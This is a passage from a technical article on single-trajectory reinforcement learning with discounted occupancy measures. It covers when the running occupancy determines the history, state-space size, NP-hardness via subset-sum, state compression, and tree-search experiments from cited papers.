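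For short histories, we can list every discount factor that produces a collision. There are none for histories of two actions and only 0.618 for histories of three. Histories of four actions add three more.

| γ | Equation | Sequences with equal running occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.544 | 1 = γ + γ² + γ³ | a, b, b, b and b, a, a, a |
| 0.618 | 1 = γ + γ² | a, b, b and b, a, a |
| 0.682 | 1 = γ + γ³ | a, b, a, b and b, a, a, a |
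| 0.755 | 1 = γ² + γ³ | a, a, b, b and b, a, a, a |

In other processes, the transitions may rule out the colliding sequences. For example, if the agent can never return to a state, it visits each pair at most once. The entry for a visited pair is then a single power of γ, which gives the step of the visit. The running occupancy therefore determines the history for every γ.

Number theorists know these polynomials from Bernoulli convolutions. A Bernoulli convolution is the distribution of the infinite sum of ±λ^t, where a fair coin decides each sign. For the coin-tossing agent of the first section, the occupancy of action a has this distribution with λ = γ, up to a shift and a change of scale. An exact overlap occurs when two different sign sequences of the same finite length have the same sum. *Self-similar measures associated to a homogeneous system of three maps* (2020) gives the same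 criterion for an exact overlap, namely that λ must be a root of a polynomial with coefficients −1, 0 and 1.

### Discount factors without collisions

If γ is at most 1/2, each visit has more weight than all later visits combined. Let k be the first step with c_k ≠ 0. The later terms add up to less than γ^(k+1)/(1−γ) in absolute value, which is at most γ^k, so they can't cancel the term at step k. The agent can also recover its history from o, because the pair it visited at step 0 is the only one with an entry of at least 1. It can then subtract 1 from that entry, divide the vector by γ, and find the next pair in the same way.

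Rational discount factors are also safe. Write γ = p/q in lowest terms, with q at least 2, and let m be the last step with c_m ≠ 0. Multiplying the equation by q^m gives

c_0 q^m + c_1 p q^(m−1) + … + c_m p^m = 0.

Every term except the last is divisible by q, so q must divide p^m as well. This is impossible because p and q have no common factor.

When γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, each with one more decimal place than the last, so the pair the agent visited last has the entry with the most decimal places. Suppose o(a) = 1.729 and o(b) = 1.71. The last action was a, and subtracting its weight of 0.729 leaves 1 and 1.71. The action before that was b, and subtracting its weight of 0.81 leaves 1 and 0.9. Repeating these steps gives the full sequence a, b, b, a.

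Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, used the same divisibility argument for a related kind of memory. Their memory trace is an exponential moving average of the agent's observations, for environments in which the agent sees only part of the state. Apart from a constant factor, the trace of a sequence is the running occupancy of the reversed sequence, so a forgetting factor produces collisions exactly when the same discount factor does. They prove that the trace determines every finite history if the forgetting factor is rational and the observations are linearly independent vectors, and they give a counterexample for an irrational factor. The claim of Santos and colleagues lacks the restriction to rational factors.

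The running occupancy determines the whole history if the discount factor γ is transcendental, because by definition a transcendental number isn't a root of any non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients. One example is γ = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, which corresponds to continuous discounting at a rate of 0.1 per step.

The remaining values of γ are irrational roots of integer polynomials, and some of these are safe too. For example, if the weight of a visit halves every k steps, then γ = 2^(−1/k). For k ≥ 2, *Spacings and pair correlations for finite Bernoulli convolutions* (Benjamini and Solomyak, 2008) includes these values in a class for which no two sums coincide.

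A simple test rules out collisions at many other values of γ. After we divide out any common power of γ, the polynomial for a collision starts and ends with a coefficient of 1 or −1. Gauss's lemma implies that the simplest integer polynomial with root γ does too. A quadratic must therefore be x² + nx + 1 or x² + nx − 1 for some integer n. Only x² + x − 1 has a root between 1/2 and 1. Its root in that range is about 0.618, so no other solution of a quadratic equation with integer coefficients causes a collision at a discount factor below 1.

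A number can pass this test and still be safe. The irreducible polynomial x³ + 2x² − x − 1 has roots of about 0.802, −0.555 and −2.247. As *On the Hausdorff Dimension of Bernoulli Convolutions* (2018) notes, an equation with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 that holds at one root of an irreducible polynomial holds at the others too. No such equation holds at the third root, because each power of it is larger in absolute value than all lower powers combined, so the terms can't cancel. The first root, about 0.802, is therefore a safe discount factor.

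### How common collisions are

There are countably many nonzero polynomials with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and each has finitely many roots. With probability one, a discount factor drawn at random from an interval is therefore not a root of any of them, so the running occupancy determines the whole history.

But unsafe discount factors exist arbitrarily close to every number between 1/2 and 1. Benjamini and Solomyak prove this with a greedy procedure. It starts from 1, subtracts γ, and then goes through the higher powers of γ in order, subtracting each one that does not exceed the remainder. After k powers, the remainder is less than γ^k. Increasing γ slightly then makes the remainder exactly zero, which gives a root just above the original number.

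For γ = 0.9, subtracting γ from 1 leaves 0.1. The largest power of 0.9 that fits in this is 0.9^22 ≈ 0.0985, which leaves a remainder of about 0.0015. The equation 1 = γ + γ^22 holds exactly at γ ≈ 0.9004, so raising the discount factor by about 0.0004 gives two different histories of 23 actions the same running occupancy. At γ = 0.9, the running occupancies of these histories differ by about 0.0015 in each entry.

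### What a one-to-one map adds

If the final cost depends only on the running occupancy, the occupancy MDP preserves the value of every policy, as the previous section showed. Collisions are then harmless, and merging histories only makes the state space smaller.

When the map is one-to-one, however, every history-dependent policy also has its own counterpart on augmented states, which chooses each action with the same probability after every history. For example, a policy whose fourth action repeats its first takes a after the history a, b, b, and takes b after the history b, a, a. At γ ≈ 0.618, no rule based on the augmented state can do this, because both histories have the same running occupancy. At γ = 0.9, their running occupancies are (1, 1.71) and (1.71, 1), so a rule can treat them differently.

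The map also lets us express any objective on truncated trajectories as a final cost. Let g be any function that assigns a cost to the first H state-action pairs. If each sequence of pairs has a different final running occupancy, we can define f at that occupancy to be the cost g assigns to the sequence, so the agent's final cost is exactly g. This covers objectives that have little to do with visit frequencies, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, or delivering coffee only after someone has asked for it.

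Suppose the cost is 0 if the agent takes a for the first time before it takes b for the first time, and 1 otherwise. At γ ≈ 0.618, no function of the occupancy can express this, because a, b, b and b, a, a have the same occupancy but should cost 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 such a function exists, but it must change sharply between similar occupancies, as in the previous section, and even more sharply if a and b come late. Suppose the agent takes a third action, c, for the first 50 of 100 steps, then a and b once each in either order, and then c again. After rescaling, the absolute differences between the two possible final occupancies add up to only about 0.0001, but the costs differ by 1. The Lipschitz constant L must therefore be at least 9,700. The truncation bound 4Lγ^H is then about 1, as large as the whole range of the cost, so it gives no useful guarantee.

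Eberhard and colleagues find the same problem with memory traces. If a function takes different values on two histories that share their last m observations, its Lipschitz constant must be at least the difference in value divided by √2 λ^m, where λ is the forgetting factor. With memory traces, old events are hard to distinguish, rather than late ones as with the running occupancy.

### Infinite trajectories

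Expressing arbitrary objectives in this way requires truncating the horizon. Over an infinite horizon, for every γ ≥ 1/2, including rational values, some distinct histories have the same occupancy. For example, at γ = 1/2, taking a once and then b forever gives o(a) = 1 and o(b) = 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, and taking b once and then a forever gives the same result.

For larger γ, we can construct a collision with the greedy procedure of Benjamini and Solomyak. If we never stop subtracting, the remainder goes to zero, so 1 equals an infinite sum of different powers of γ. At γ = 0.9, this sum begins with the powers 1, 22 and 62. Now consider two infinite trajectories:

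- In the first, the agent takes b at the steps in this sum and a at all others, including step 0.
- In the second, it takes b at step 0 and a at all later steps.

The total weight of b is 1 in both trajectories, so they have the same occupancy, but the first begins with a and the second with b. At γ = 0.9, then, even an objective as simple as taking a first is not a function of the infinite-horizon occupancy, although it is a function of the occupancy over every finite horizon.

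The infinite occupancy determines the whole trajectory when γ < 1/2. This follows from a bound that Eberhard and colleagues prove for memory traces. If two sequences of observations differ somewhere in their last m steps, their memory traces are at least √2 (1−2λ) λ^(m−1) apart when λ is at most 1/2. The bound is positive for λ < 1/2, even if the sequences are infinite, and it applies to the occupancy once the order of the steps is reversed. Such a heavy discount is rarely practical, since the first step alone has more than half of the total weight.

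### Finite precision

Even where the map is one-to-one, the agent can recover its history only if it stores the running occupancy precisely enough. With two actions, there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, action sequences of 100 steps. At γ = 0.9, each gives a different value of o(a) between 0 and 10. The gaps between neighbouring values add up to at most 10, so two of the sequences must have values that differ by no more than 10/(2^100 − 1), which is less than 10^−29. Their values of o(b) differ by the same amount, because o(a) + o(b) is the same for every sequence of this length.

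By the same argument, at least two sequences must have values of o less than 10^−15 apart after only 54 steps. This is about the resolution of 64-bit floating-point numbers of o's magnitude. A program that stores o in this format therefore can't reliably reconstruct long histories, even though the exact map from histories to o is one-to-one.

The agent could store o exactly instead. At γ = 0.9, an entry has up to 99 decimal places after 100 steps, which takes about 330 bits. The sequence of 100 actions takes only 100 bits. If an objective requires the whole history, storing the history directly therefore takes less memory.

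Surprisingly, distinct running occupancies are much easier to tell apart at γ ≈ 0.618, where exact collisions occur. We can show this with a lemma from *On the Hausdorff Dimension of Bernoulli Convolutions*. Let D be a non-zero difference between two values of o(a) after N steps, and let β = 1/γ be the golden ratio. Multiplying D by β^(N−1) gives P(β), where P is a polynomial with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. The golden ratio is a root of x² − x − 1, and the other root is −γ. By the lemma, P(β)·P(−γ) is an integer. It isn't zero, so its absolute value is at least 1. Since

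|P(−γ)| ≤ 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) = 1/γ²,

|P(β)| is at least γ², and therefore |D| is at least γ^(N+1). After 100 steps, this is about 8 × 10^−22, roughly a hundred million times the guaranteed upper limit on the smallest gap at γ = 0.9. Many sequences share a value at γ ≈ 0.618, which leaves more room between the values that remain.

For many objectives, the agent doesn't need to distinguish such close occupancies. If f has Lipschitz constant L and rounding changes the entries of the final occupancy by a total of at most δ, the cost changes by at most Lδ. In an imitation problem with L = 2, a total rounding error of 10^−12 changes the cost by at most 2 × 10^−12.

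## The size of the augmented state space and the hardness of the problem

The running occupancy is a vector with one entry per state-action pair, regardless of the trajectory's length. But backward induction computes a value for every augmented state, so its running time depends on how many different occupancy vectors can occur.

### Counting the states

Let n = |S||A| be the number of state-action pairs. Suppose every transition is possible and the process can start in any state. A history with l actions consists of l pairs followed by the current state, so there are |S|·n^l such histories. If every history has a different running occupancy, as is the case for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, there are also |S|·n^l augmented states at step l.

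Without discounting, o holds ordinary visit counts, and every ordering of the same visits gives the same vector. Each vector corresponds to a row of l dots for the visits and n−1 bars that separate one pair's visits from the next pair's. Choosing which n−1 of the row's l+n−1 places hold bars fixes the counts, so there are C(l+n−1, n−1) vectors, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With |S| states, this gives |S|·C(l+n−1, n−1) augmented states, though there may be fewer if some transitions are impossible.

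The table compares the two for n = 4, for example two states with two actions each. It leaves out the factor |S|, which is the same in both columns.

| Actions so far | Discounted, 4^l | Undiscounted, C(l+3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 286 |
| 100 | about 1.6 × 10^60 | 176,851 |

Over a 100-step run, the undiscounted problem has about 9.2 million augmented states, few enough for an ordinary computer to handle. The discounted problem has too many to list, even for discount factors at which different histories can produce the same running occupancy. At γ ≈ 0.618, for example, two actions still give about 1.5 × 10^21 different running occupancies after 100 steps.

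For a fixed number n of state-action pairs, the number of possible count vectors after l steps grows only like l^(n−1). Because n is in the exponent, this number stays manageable only when there are few pairs. On a grid with 16 cells and four moves, n is 64, and there can be up to 4 × 10^61 count vectors after 200 steps.

### A shorter description of equally many histories

Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their occupancy MDP has as many states as the extended MDP, although a running occupancy is a shorter description than a full history. A short description can still take many values, just as a single 100-digit number can take as many values as a list of 100 digits. With a suitable γ, the digits of the running occupancy's entries encode the order of the visits in much the same way.

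Because different histories never lead to the same augmented state, a planner also can't reuse a solution from one history for another. With undiscounted counts, the histories ab and ba in a one-state process lead to the same augmented state, so the planner solves the rest of the problem once for both, whereas with γ = 0.9 it has to solve it twice.

The backward induction showed that the equivalence also holds in the undiscounted case, which Santos and colleagues had left open. Without discounting, their map is no longer one-to-one, which makes the state space small.

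Storing visit counts instead of full histories would shrink the state space in the fixed-length tasks of Mutti and colleagues. Their imitation task has two states and 12 steps, which gives 4,096 sequences of states but only 13 possible splits of the visits. Their extended MDP grows exponentially because it stores the order of the visits, which their objectives ignore. They took its size as a sign that single-trial problems are much harder than ordinary ones, but that doesn't follow when the number of states is fixed.

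### Subset-sum as a decision process

When the number of states can grow, the problem is hard with or without discounting. Santos and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some deterministic history-dependent policy has F_{1,H}(π) ≤ λ, for a given threshold λ. They start from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any subset of some given non-negative integers adds up to a target k.

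Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8. We turn this into a decision process as follows.

1. There are four states, s_0 to s_3. The agent starts in s_0 and moves on by one state at every step, whatever it does. Once in s_3, it stays there.
2. In each state the agent chooses "include" or "leave out". Its choice in s_0 concerns the number 3, its choice in s_1 the number 5, and its choice in s_2 the number 6.
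3. Let γ = 1/2 and H = 3. The three visits have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 after rescaling.
4. Define a vector w with the entries 3 · 7/4 = 21/4 for including in s_0, 5 · 7/2 = 35/2 for including in s_1, and 6 · 7 = 42 for including in s_2. All other entries are 0.
5. The objective is f(d) = (w·d − 8)².

The entries of w undo the discounting. For example, including the 5 adds 35/2 · 2/7 = 5 to w·d. So w·d̂ is the sum of the included numbers on every trajectory.

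| Included numbers | Sum | Cost f |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3, 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 5, 6 | 11 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 14 | 36 |

A policy that includes 3 and 5 and leaves out 6 has cost 0, so the answer is yes. With target 7, the lowest cost would be 1, so the answer would be no.

The construction works for any N numbers n_0, …, n_{N−1}. The chain then has N+1 states, H is at least N, and the entry of w for including n_i is

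n_i (1−γ^H) / ((1−γ) γ^i).

We can write all this down in polynomial time because, for a fixed rational γ, the factor γ^i adds only a bounded number of digits per step. A deterministic policy produces one trajectory, whose cost is 0 exactly when the included numbers add up to k. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether some policy π achieves F_{1,H}(π) ≤ 0 would therefore solve subset-sum, and hence every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

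### Where the difficulty comes from

The objective in this proof is the square of a linear function, so it is smooth and convex. Convexity makes the infinite-trials problem easy because expected occupancies fill a convex region that an optimiser can move through gradually. Single trajectories don't fill such a region, and the example has only eight of them.

Suppose the target is 7 and the agent includes each number with probability 1/2. The expected sum is then (3 + 5 + 6)/2 = 7, so the infinite-trials cost is 0. But no single run has a sum of 7, and the expected cost of a run is the variance of the sum, (9 + 25 + 36)/4 = 17.5.

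The problem is hard even though the transitions are deterministic and the agent needs no memory. The agent chooses only once in each state that matters, so a deterministic stationary policy can produce any combination of choices. Restricting the agent to such policies therefore wouldn't make the problem easier.

Santos and colleagues also describe f as strictly convex, which isn't quite right, because shifting weight from one "leave out" pair to another doesn't change f. With H = N, we can make f strictly convex by adding the squared distance between d and the expected occupancy of an agent that tosses a fair coin in every state. This distance is the same on every trajectory, so it only raises the threshold by a constant.

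A more important limitation is that f is steep. In the example, its Lipschitz constant over all possible occupancies is 2 · 34 · 42 = 2,856, and the constant grows with the numbers and with N. If we rescale f so that the constant is 1, the difference between a solution and a near miss shrinks to 1/2,856. The proof therefore concerns exact optimisation and doesn't rule out fast methods that come close to the optimum when f is less steep.

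The hardness proof also uses an f made for the purpose, so it doesn't establish that even exploration is hard. The earlier proof by Mutti and colleagues was meant to do that but has a gap, which a shorter argument avoids. Suppose an agent moves among N places joined by one-way links, where each action follows a link and the agent stays where it is at a dead end. If it makes N visits, counting its start, the entropy of its visits reaches the maximum, log N, exactly when it visits every place once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. Discounting doesn't make the problem easier, because two visits to the same place merge their weights and lower the entropy, so only a route without repeats attains the maximum.

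### Polynomial in the size of which problem?

Standard algorithms solve an MDP in time polynomial in its size. This is consistent with the hardness result because the occupancy MDP can be exponentially larger than the original problem. The chain for N numbers has N+1 states, but the agent can reach 2^l augmented states at step l. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 for three numbers and more than 2 × 10^15 for 50.

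Undiscounted counts are no better here, because the agent makes each choice only once, so the counts record every choice. This agrees with the formula for the number of count vectors, which is polynomial in l only if n is fixed. In the chain, n grows with the number of steps.

Mutti and colleagues argue that the size of the extended MDP rules out an efficient conversion to an ordinary MDP. The size of one construction can't prove this, since a smaller one might exist. A hardness proof does make an efficient conversion unlikely, because such a conversion would imply P = NP.

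If the numbers in a subset-sum problem are small, the agent can use a smaller state space by storing the sum so far instead of the running occupancy. In the example, the possible sums are 0 and 3 after the first choice, then 0, 3, 5 and 8, and finally the eight sums in the table. The sums at each step are all different, so storing them doesn't reduce the number of states here. But with 100 numbers of at most 1,000 each, the sum is never above 100,000, so there are at most 100,001 possible sums at each step and about 10 million augmented states in total. By comparison, there are 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 running occupancies at the last step alone. Backward induction solves the smaller problem quickly.

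With 30-digit numbers, the sums may all be different again, so this method is fast only for small numbers. The exploration problem with N places contains no large numbers, and a similar shortcut for it would again imply P = NP.

### Storing only what the objective uses

The sum so far is enough because the objective depends on the occupancy only through w·d. Other objectives also depend on only part of the running occupancy, and the agent can drop the rest without loss.

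If f ignores actions, as in the exploration tasks of Mutti and colleagues, the agent only needs a count for each state. With two states and two actions, there are then 2^l discounted vectors instead of 4^l. Without discounting, there are 101 vectors after 100 steps instead of 176,851. However, state counts are not enough for an objective that involves actions, such as matching the actions of a demonstrator.

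A greater saving is possible if the objective has the form

f(d) = g(c_1·d, …, c_k·d)

for k cost vectors and some function g. Santos and colleagues use this form for tasks with several objectives in their risk-averse version. The agent can keep k accumulated costs, each updated like the single total in the earlier reductions, and apply g to the rescaled totals at the end. Together with the time step, these totals meet the three conditions for a valid summary.

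When the objective is the worst of several costs, g is the maximum. The adversarial experiment of Santos and colleagues has three cost functions, so it would be enough to track three accumulated costs and the time step, although their method keeps the whole vector of visit counts. If each cost is 0 or 1 at every step and there is no discounting, the accumulated costs have at most 101³, or about a million, possible combinations after 100 steps, regardless of the number of states and actions.

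With discounting, the memory gets shorter but may still take exponentially many values. For example, a cost of 1 for a and 0 for b gives z = o(a), which takes 2^l values at γ = 0.9. The agent also can't switch to new cost vectors halfway through a run, because it hasn't recorded the visits needed to compute their totals. Every f has this form if k is as large as n, so the method is useful only when k is small. It doesn't help with negative entropy or the squared distance to a demonstrator, because they depend on each entry separately.

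In *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes*, Folch, Shafei and colleagues (2024) study an objective with many states but a small k. They plan experiments to find the best setting when each setting limits the next one, for example in a chemical reactor whose inputs can only change slowly. How informative the experiments are depends on which settings the agent has tried, but not on their order.

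If a vector Φ(x) of m features describes each setting x, an m × m matrix summarises all experiments so far. An experiment at x adds Φ(x)Φ(x)ᵀ/σ² to the matrix, where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. Because the matrix is symmetric, it has only m(m+1)/2 distinct entries, each a running total. With ten features that is 55 numbers, even if there are thousands of settings. The summary is exact only while the list of settings that could still be the best stays fixed, and new measurements can rule some of them out.

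Folch and colleagues re-plan as they go instead of solving an MDP over such matrices. Each time, they combine the visits so far with the expected visits still to come. This ignores random variation in the remaining visits, as the infinite-trials objective does, but lets them plan more than a hundred steps ahead. They report that methods that include all past observations in the state usually plan fewer than three steps ahead.

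Two papers from 2026 use exact summaries of accumulated costs or rewards. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* treats risk measures of the total cost, which is the case k = 1. Its augmented MDP adds one number to the state, the total so far, which lies between 0 and t at stage t. In *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, an agent makes several attempts and receives the score of the best one. The paper proves that some deterministic policy based on a compressed history is as good as the best policy with full memory. Histories with the same compressed version have the same best earlier return and the same return for the current attempt, and these two numbers determine the final score.

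### Rounding the running occupancy

If the objective needs every entry, the agent can still store the entries less precisely. Suppose it keeps the time step t and n−1 of the n entries, with each entry stored as a multiple of a grid width η. When it visits one of these pairs, it adds γ^t to that pair's entry and rounds down to a multiple of η. It doesn't need to store the last entry, because all n entries add up to 1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1), which it can calculate from t.

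Each step removes less than η from one stored entry, and the same amount ends up in the last entry. After H steps, the absolute differences between the rounded and the true vector therefore add up to at most 2Hη. Rescaling multiplies them by κ = (1−γ)/(1−γ^H). If f has Lipschitz constant L, rounding changes the final cost of any trajectory by at most

δ = 2LκHη.

The next rounded vector depends only on the current one, the time step and the visited pair, so we again have an ordinary MDP. Let F be the true truncated objective, F̃ the one with rounding, π̃ an optimal policy for F̃, and π* an optimal policy for F. Then

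F(π̃) ≤ F̃(π̃) + δ ≤ F̃(π*) + δ ≤ F(π*) + 2δ,

so the agent loses at most 2δ = 4LκHη by rounding. To keep the loss below ε, it can use η = ε/(4LκH). No entry is larger than 1/κ, so each stored entry takes at most 4LH/ε + 1 values, and there are at most

|S| (4LH/ε + 1)^(n−1)

augmented states at each step. For a fixed number of pairs and a fixed L, this grows polynomially with H, as undiscounted counts do. There is no contradiction with the subset-sum proof, in which both n and L grow.

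For an imitation problem with L = 2, H = 100 and a permitted loss of 0.1, each stored entry takes at most 8,001 values. With one state and two actions, the agent stores a single entry, so at most 8,001 values replace 2^100 histories. With n = 4, it stores three entries, which allow up to about 5 × 10^11 combinations. That is far below 4^100 but still too many to list.

The agent must store the time step separately because the rounded entries eventually stop changing. With γ = 0.9, the grid width in this example is 0.00125. From step 64 on, each visit weighs less than this width, so rounding down removes it. The loss on this grid still stays below 0.075 however far we extend the horizon, because the late visits have so little weight in total.

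Negative entropy has no Lipschitz constant, but the continuity bound from the section on the 2025 reduction can replace L in the calculation of δ.

### Too many pairs for a grid

Eberhard and colleagues studied a similar question for memory traces, to find out how much data an agent needs to learn from them. They bounded the number of points needed to approximate every possible trace to within a distance r. With n possible observations, the number of points in a grid grows like (1/r)^(n−1). Because the exponent is n−1, a grid is of little use with hundreds of pairs. If only the most recent observations are kept, which have the most weight in a trace, the number grows like (1/r)^(log n / log(1/λ)), where λ is the forgetting factor.

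At λ = 0.9, the exponents for four observations are 3 for the grid and about 13 for keeping recent observations, so the grid is better. For 1,000 observations they are 999 and about 66, so keeping recent observations is better. The running occupancy gives the earliest visits the most weight, so the equivalent of keeping recent observations is shortening the truncation horizon. With many pairs, this reduces the number of states more than coarsening the grid does, though the number of histories remains enormous.

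The agent could also count visits to groups of similar states, as Mutti and colleagues suggest for their decaying visit counts. This can lose a substantial amount of entropy. If each group contains four states, an agent can visit all groups equally often but only one state in each, which leaves its entropy log 4 ≈ 1.39 below the maximum. In the mountain-car task, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, Santos and colleagues merged the world states themselves into a 10 × 10 grid. This also shortens the occupancy vector, but the next cell then also depends on where the car is within the current cell, so the process is only approximately Markov.

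Visit counts rounded on a logarithmic scale would fail the updating condition if an agent used them as its memory. An agent that knows only that it has made between four and seven visits can't tell whether the next one is the eighth. Such rounding seems attractive because one more visit matters less after a thousand visits than after one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a summary of this kind, called a profile, to analyse how fast algorithms learn. The profile records roughly how often each visit count has doubled.

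Mutti and colleagues also propose recurrent neural networks, which learn what to remember. Such a network updates its memory at every step, so it automatically meets the updating condition, but it is not guaranteed to keep the information that the final cost depends on. Some evidence from a related problem suggests that a fixed discounted summary can work well as input to a learning algorithm. Eberhard and colleagues trained agents in a corridor where a signal at the start indicates which way to turn at the end. Agents with memory traces handled considerably longer delays than agents that saw only their last few observations. However, that task requires remembering one signal rather than balancing many visit counts.

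Santos and colleagues leave compressing the running occupancy to future work, and their risk-averse version still stores the whole vector. In both papers, they avoid listing the augmented states by searching only from the agent's current one.

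## Solving the augmented process by tree search, with and without risk aversion

Backward induction computes the best action for every augmented state, but in a single run the agent visits only one per step. With four state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, a 100-step run visits about 100 of more than 10^60 augmented states. Santos and colleagues therefore plan online. At each step, the agent searches for a good action only for its current augmented state (s, o), takes that action, observes the next world state and updates o.

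The number of possible futures still grows exponentially with search depth. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from programs that play Go, samples some of these futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

### The four phases

The search tree starts from the agent's current augmented state, called the root. For each augmented state in the tree, the algorithm stores how often it has tried each action and the average final cost that followed. One iteration has four phases:

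1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm repeatedly picks the action with the lowest average cost minus an exploration bonus. A common bonus is C√(log N / N_a), where N counts the visits to the augmented state, N_a counts the trials of action a, and C is a constant. The algorithm then draws the next world state from P and adds γ^t to the matching entry of o. It continues until it reaches an augmented state with an untried action.
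2. **Expansion.** It tries such an action and adds the resulting augmented state to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there, it follows a simple rule, usually random choice, until step H. It keeps updating o and finally computes the cost f( (1−γ)/(1−γ^H) · o_H ).
4. **Backpropagation.** It includes this cost in the averages of all actions along the path through the tree.

After a fixed number of iterations, the agent takes the action that looks best at the root.

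In the three-state process with H = 3, suppose the agent started in s_1 and is now in s_0. One simulation returns to s_1 and gives a cost of 0.4461, and another goes to s_2 and gives 0.2255, so the agent goes to s_2. In a longer run, the cost also depends on later moves. The average cost for each move then reflects mostly random play at first, and approaches the cost of the best play as the search selects better moves more often deeper in the tree.

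At γ = 0.9, this tree is as large as the one for the extended MDP. The running occupancy makes the final cost easy to compute, but it doesn't make the search smaller.

### A cost that arrives only at the end

A simulation yields no cost until it reaches step H. Replacing this final cost with per-step costs equal to the change in the objective, as in the earlier constructions, doesn't help if every simulation runs to the end anyway. From an augmented state with running occupancy o, the remaining per-step costs sum to the final cost minus φ(o). Since φ(o) is the same for every action in that state, the comparison between actions doesn't change.

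The intermediate values do help if the algorithm stops simulations early. Suppose it stops at step h and uses φ(o_h) as an estimate of the final cost. The missing steps carry a share

w = (γ^h − γ^H) / (1 − γ^H)

of the total weight, so the error is at most 2Lw for an objective with Lipschitz constant L. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, stopping at step 44 leaves out less than 1% of the weight.

A heavy discount also makes a shallow search more useful. With four actions, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves, so 4,000 simulations are not quite enough to try each one once. At γ = 0.9, the next six steps carry 47% of the remaining weight over an infinite horizon. At γ = 0.99, they carry only 6%, so the random moves in the simulation phase determine most of the sampled cost.

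### Convergence and regret

Santos and colleagues give two guarantees for objectives bounded between f_min and f_max. The first is that the optimality gap for the truncated objective goes to zero as the number of iterations per step goes to infinity. This follows from a 2006 theorem by Kocsis and Szepesvári once f is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The second guarantee is for the infinite trajectory, where the truncation error remains and bounding it requires a Lipschitz constant.

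The other guarantee concerns speed. For some version of MCTS, n expansion steps yield a sequence of policies whose average optimality gap is at most of order 1/√n. (The literature calls this average the expected regret.)

These guarantees are compatible with the hardness result because the constant in front of 1/√n can grow exponentially with the horizon. A subset-sum problem with 20 numbers has 1,048,576 subsets, but 4,000 iterations at each of 20 steps give only 80,000 simulations. If only one subset has the right sum, the averages from early simulations may favour the wrong choices. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the search may need more than polynomially many steps in the worst case.

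### Experiments on the expected cost

The experiments used three small environments built for the purpose and three standard ones. In the small environments, an action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent to a random state. The standard ones are FrozenLake (crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice), Taxi (picking up and delivering a passenger), and mountain car. The discount factor was 0.9, with a horizon of 100 steps in the small environments and 200 in the others. The search used 4,000 iterations per step, and each setting had 10 runs.

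One baseline chose actions at random. The other was the best stationary policy for the infinite-trials objective, found by applying a standard optimisation solver to the flow equations. For the standard environments, Santos and colleagues first estimated the transition probabilities by sampling.

| Task and environment | Random policy | Infinite-trials optimum | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, small environment | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
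| Exploration, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small environment | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Worst of three costs, small environment | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

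Tree search had the lowest, and so best, average cost in every case except Taxi imitation, where it tied with the infinite-trials optimum. Santos and colleagues write that they normalised all objectives to lie between 0 and 1, but the scores for the worst-of-three-costs objective are above 1.

For exploration, a normalised score of 0 should mean perfectly even visits, and a score of 1 should mean repeated visits to a single pair. If so, tree search reached 60% of the maximum entropy on FrozenLake, compared with 52% for the infinite-trials optimum.

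The improvement on Taxi looks small, but it is probably as large as possible. No trajectory can have a higher entropy than one that never repeats a state-action pair. The entropy of such a trajectory is that of the weights (1−γ)γ^t, which is

−log(1−γ) − (γ/(1−γ)) log γ ≈ 3.25 for γ = 0.9.

Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so it has 3,000 state-action pairs and a maximum entropy of log 3,000 ≈ 8.01. The best possible normalised score is therefore 1 − 3.25/8.01 ≈ 0.59. Tree search achieved this score with no visible variation between runs.

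A similar limit may explain the tie on Taxi imitation. The squared distance to the demonstrator is

Σ d̂² − 2 Σ d̂ d_β + Σ d_β².

Taxi starts from a random situation, so the demonstrator's average visits are probably spread thinly over many pairs, which makes the last two terms small. The first term is at least (1−γ)/(1+γ) ≈ 0.053, its value when the agent never repeats a pair. Both policies scored 0.05, so both may already have been optimal.

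### Limits of the comparison

Most of the differences in the table are consistent enough to detect with ten runs. But ten runs give little information about rare failures, since a failure with a 10% probability per run has a 35% chance of not occurring in any of them.

The choice of baselines is a bigger limitation. The infinite-trials optimum is a stationary policy for a different problem, so the results confirm that a policy with memory can do better on single trajectories, but they don't show how much of the gain requires tree search. A time-dependent policy, or a simple rule such as going wherever the discounted count is smallest, might achieve much of it. There is also no optimal cost to compare with, apart from the apparent limit in Taxi.

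The search also needs a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. A 200-step run with 4,000 iterations per step takes about 80 million simulated steps, which makes sense if simulation is fast and real mistakes are serious. But an accurate simulator already predicts how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so the agent has less reason to explore the environment evenly. It might still explore to measure something the simulator doesn't contain, such as pollution along a river.

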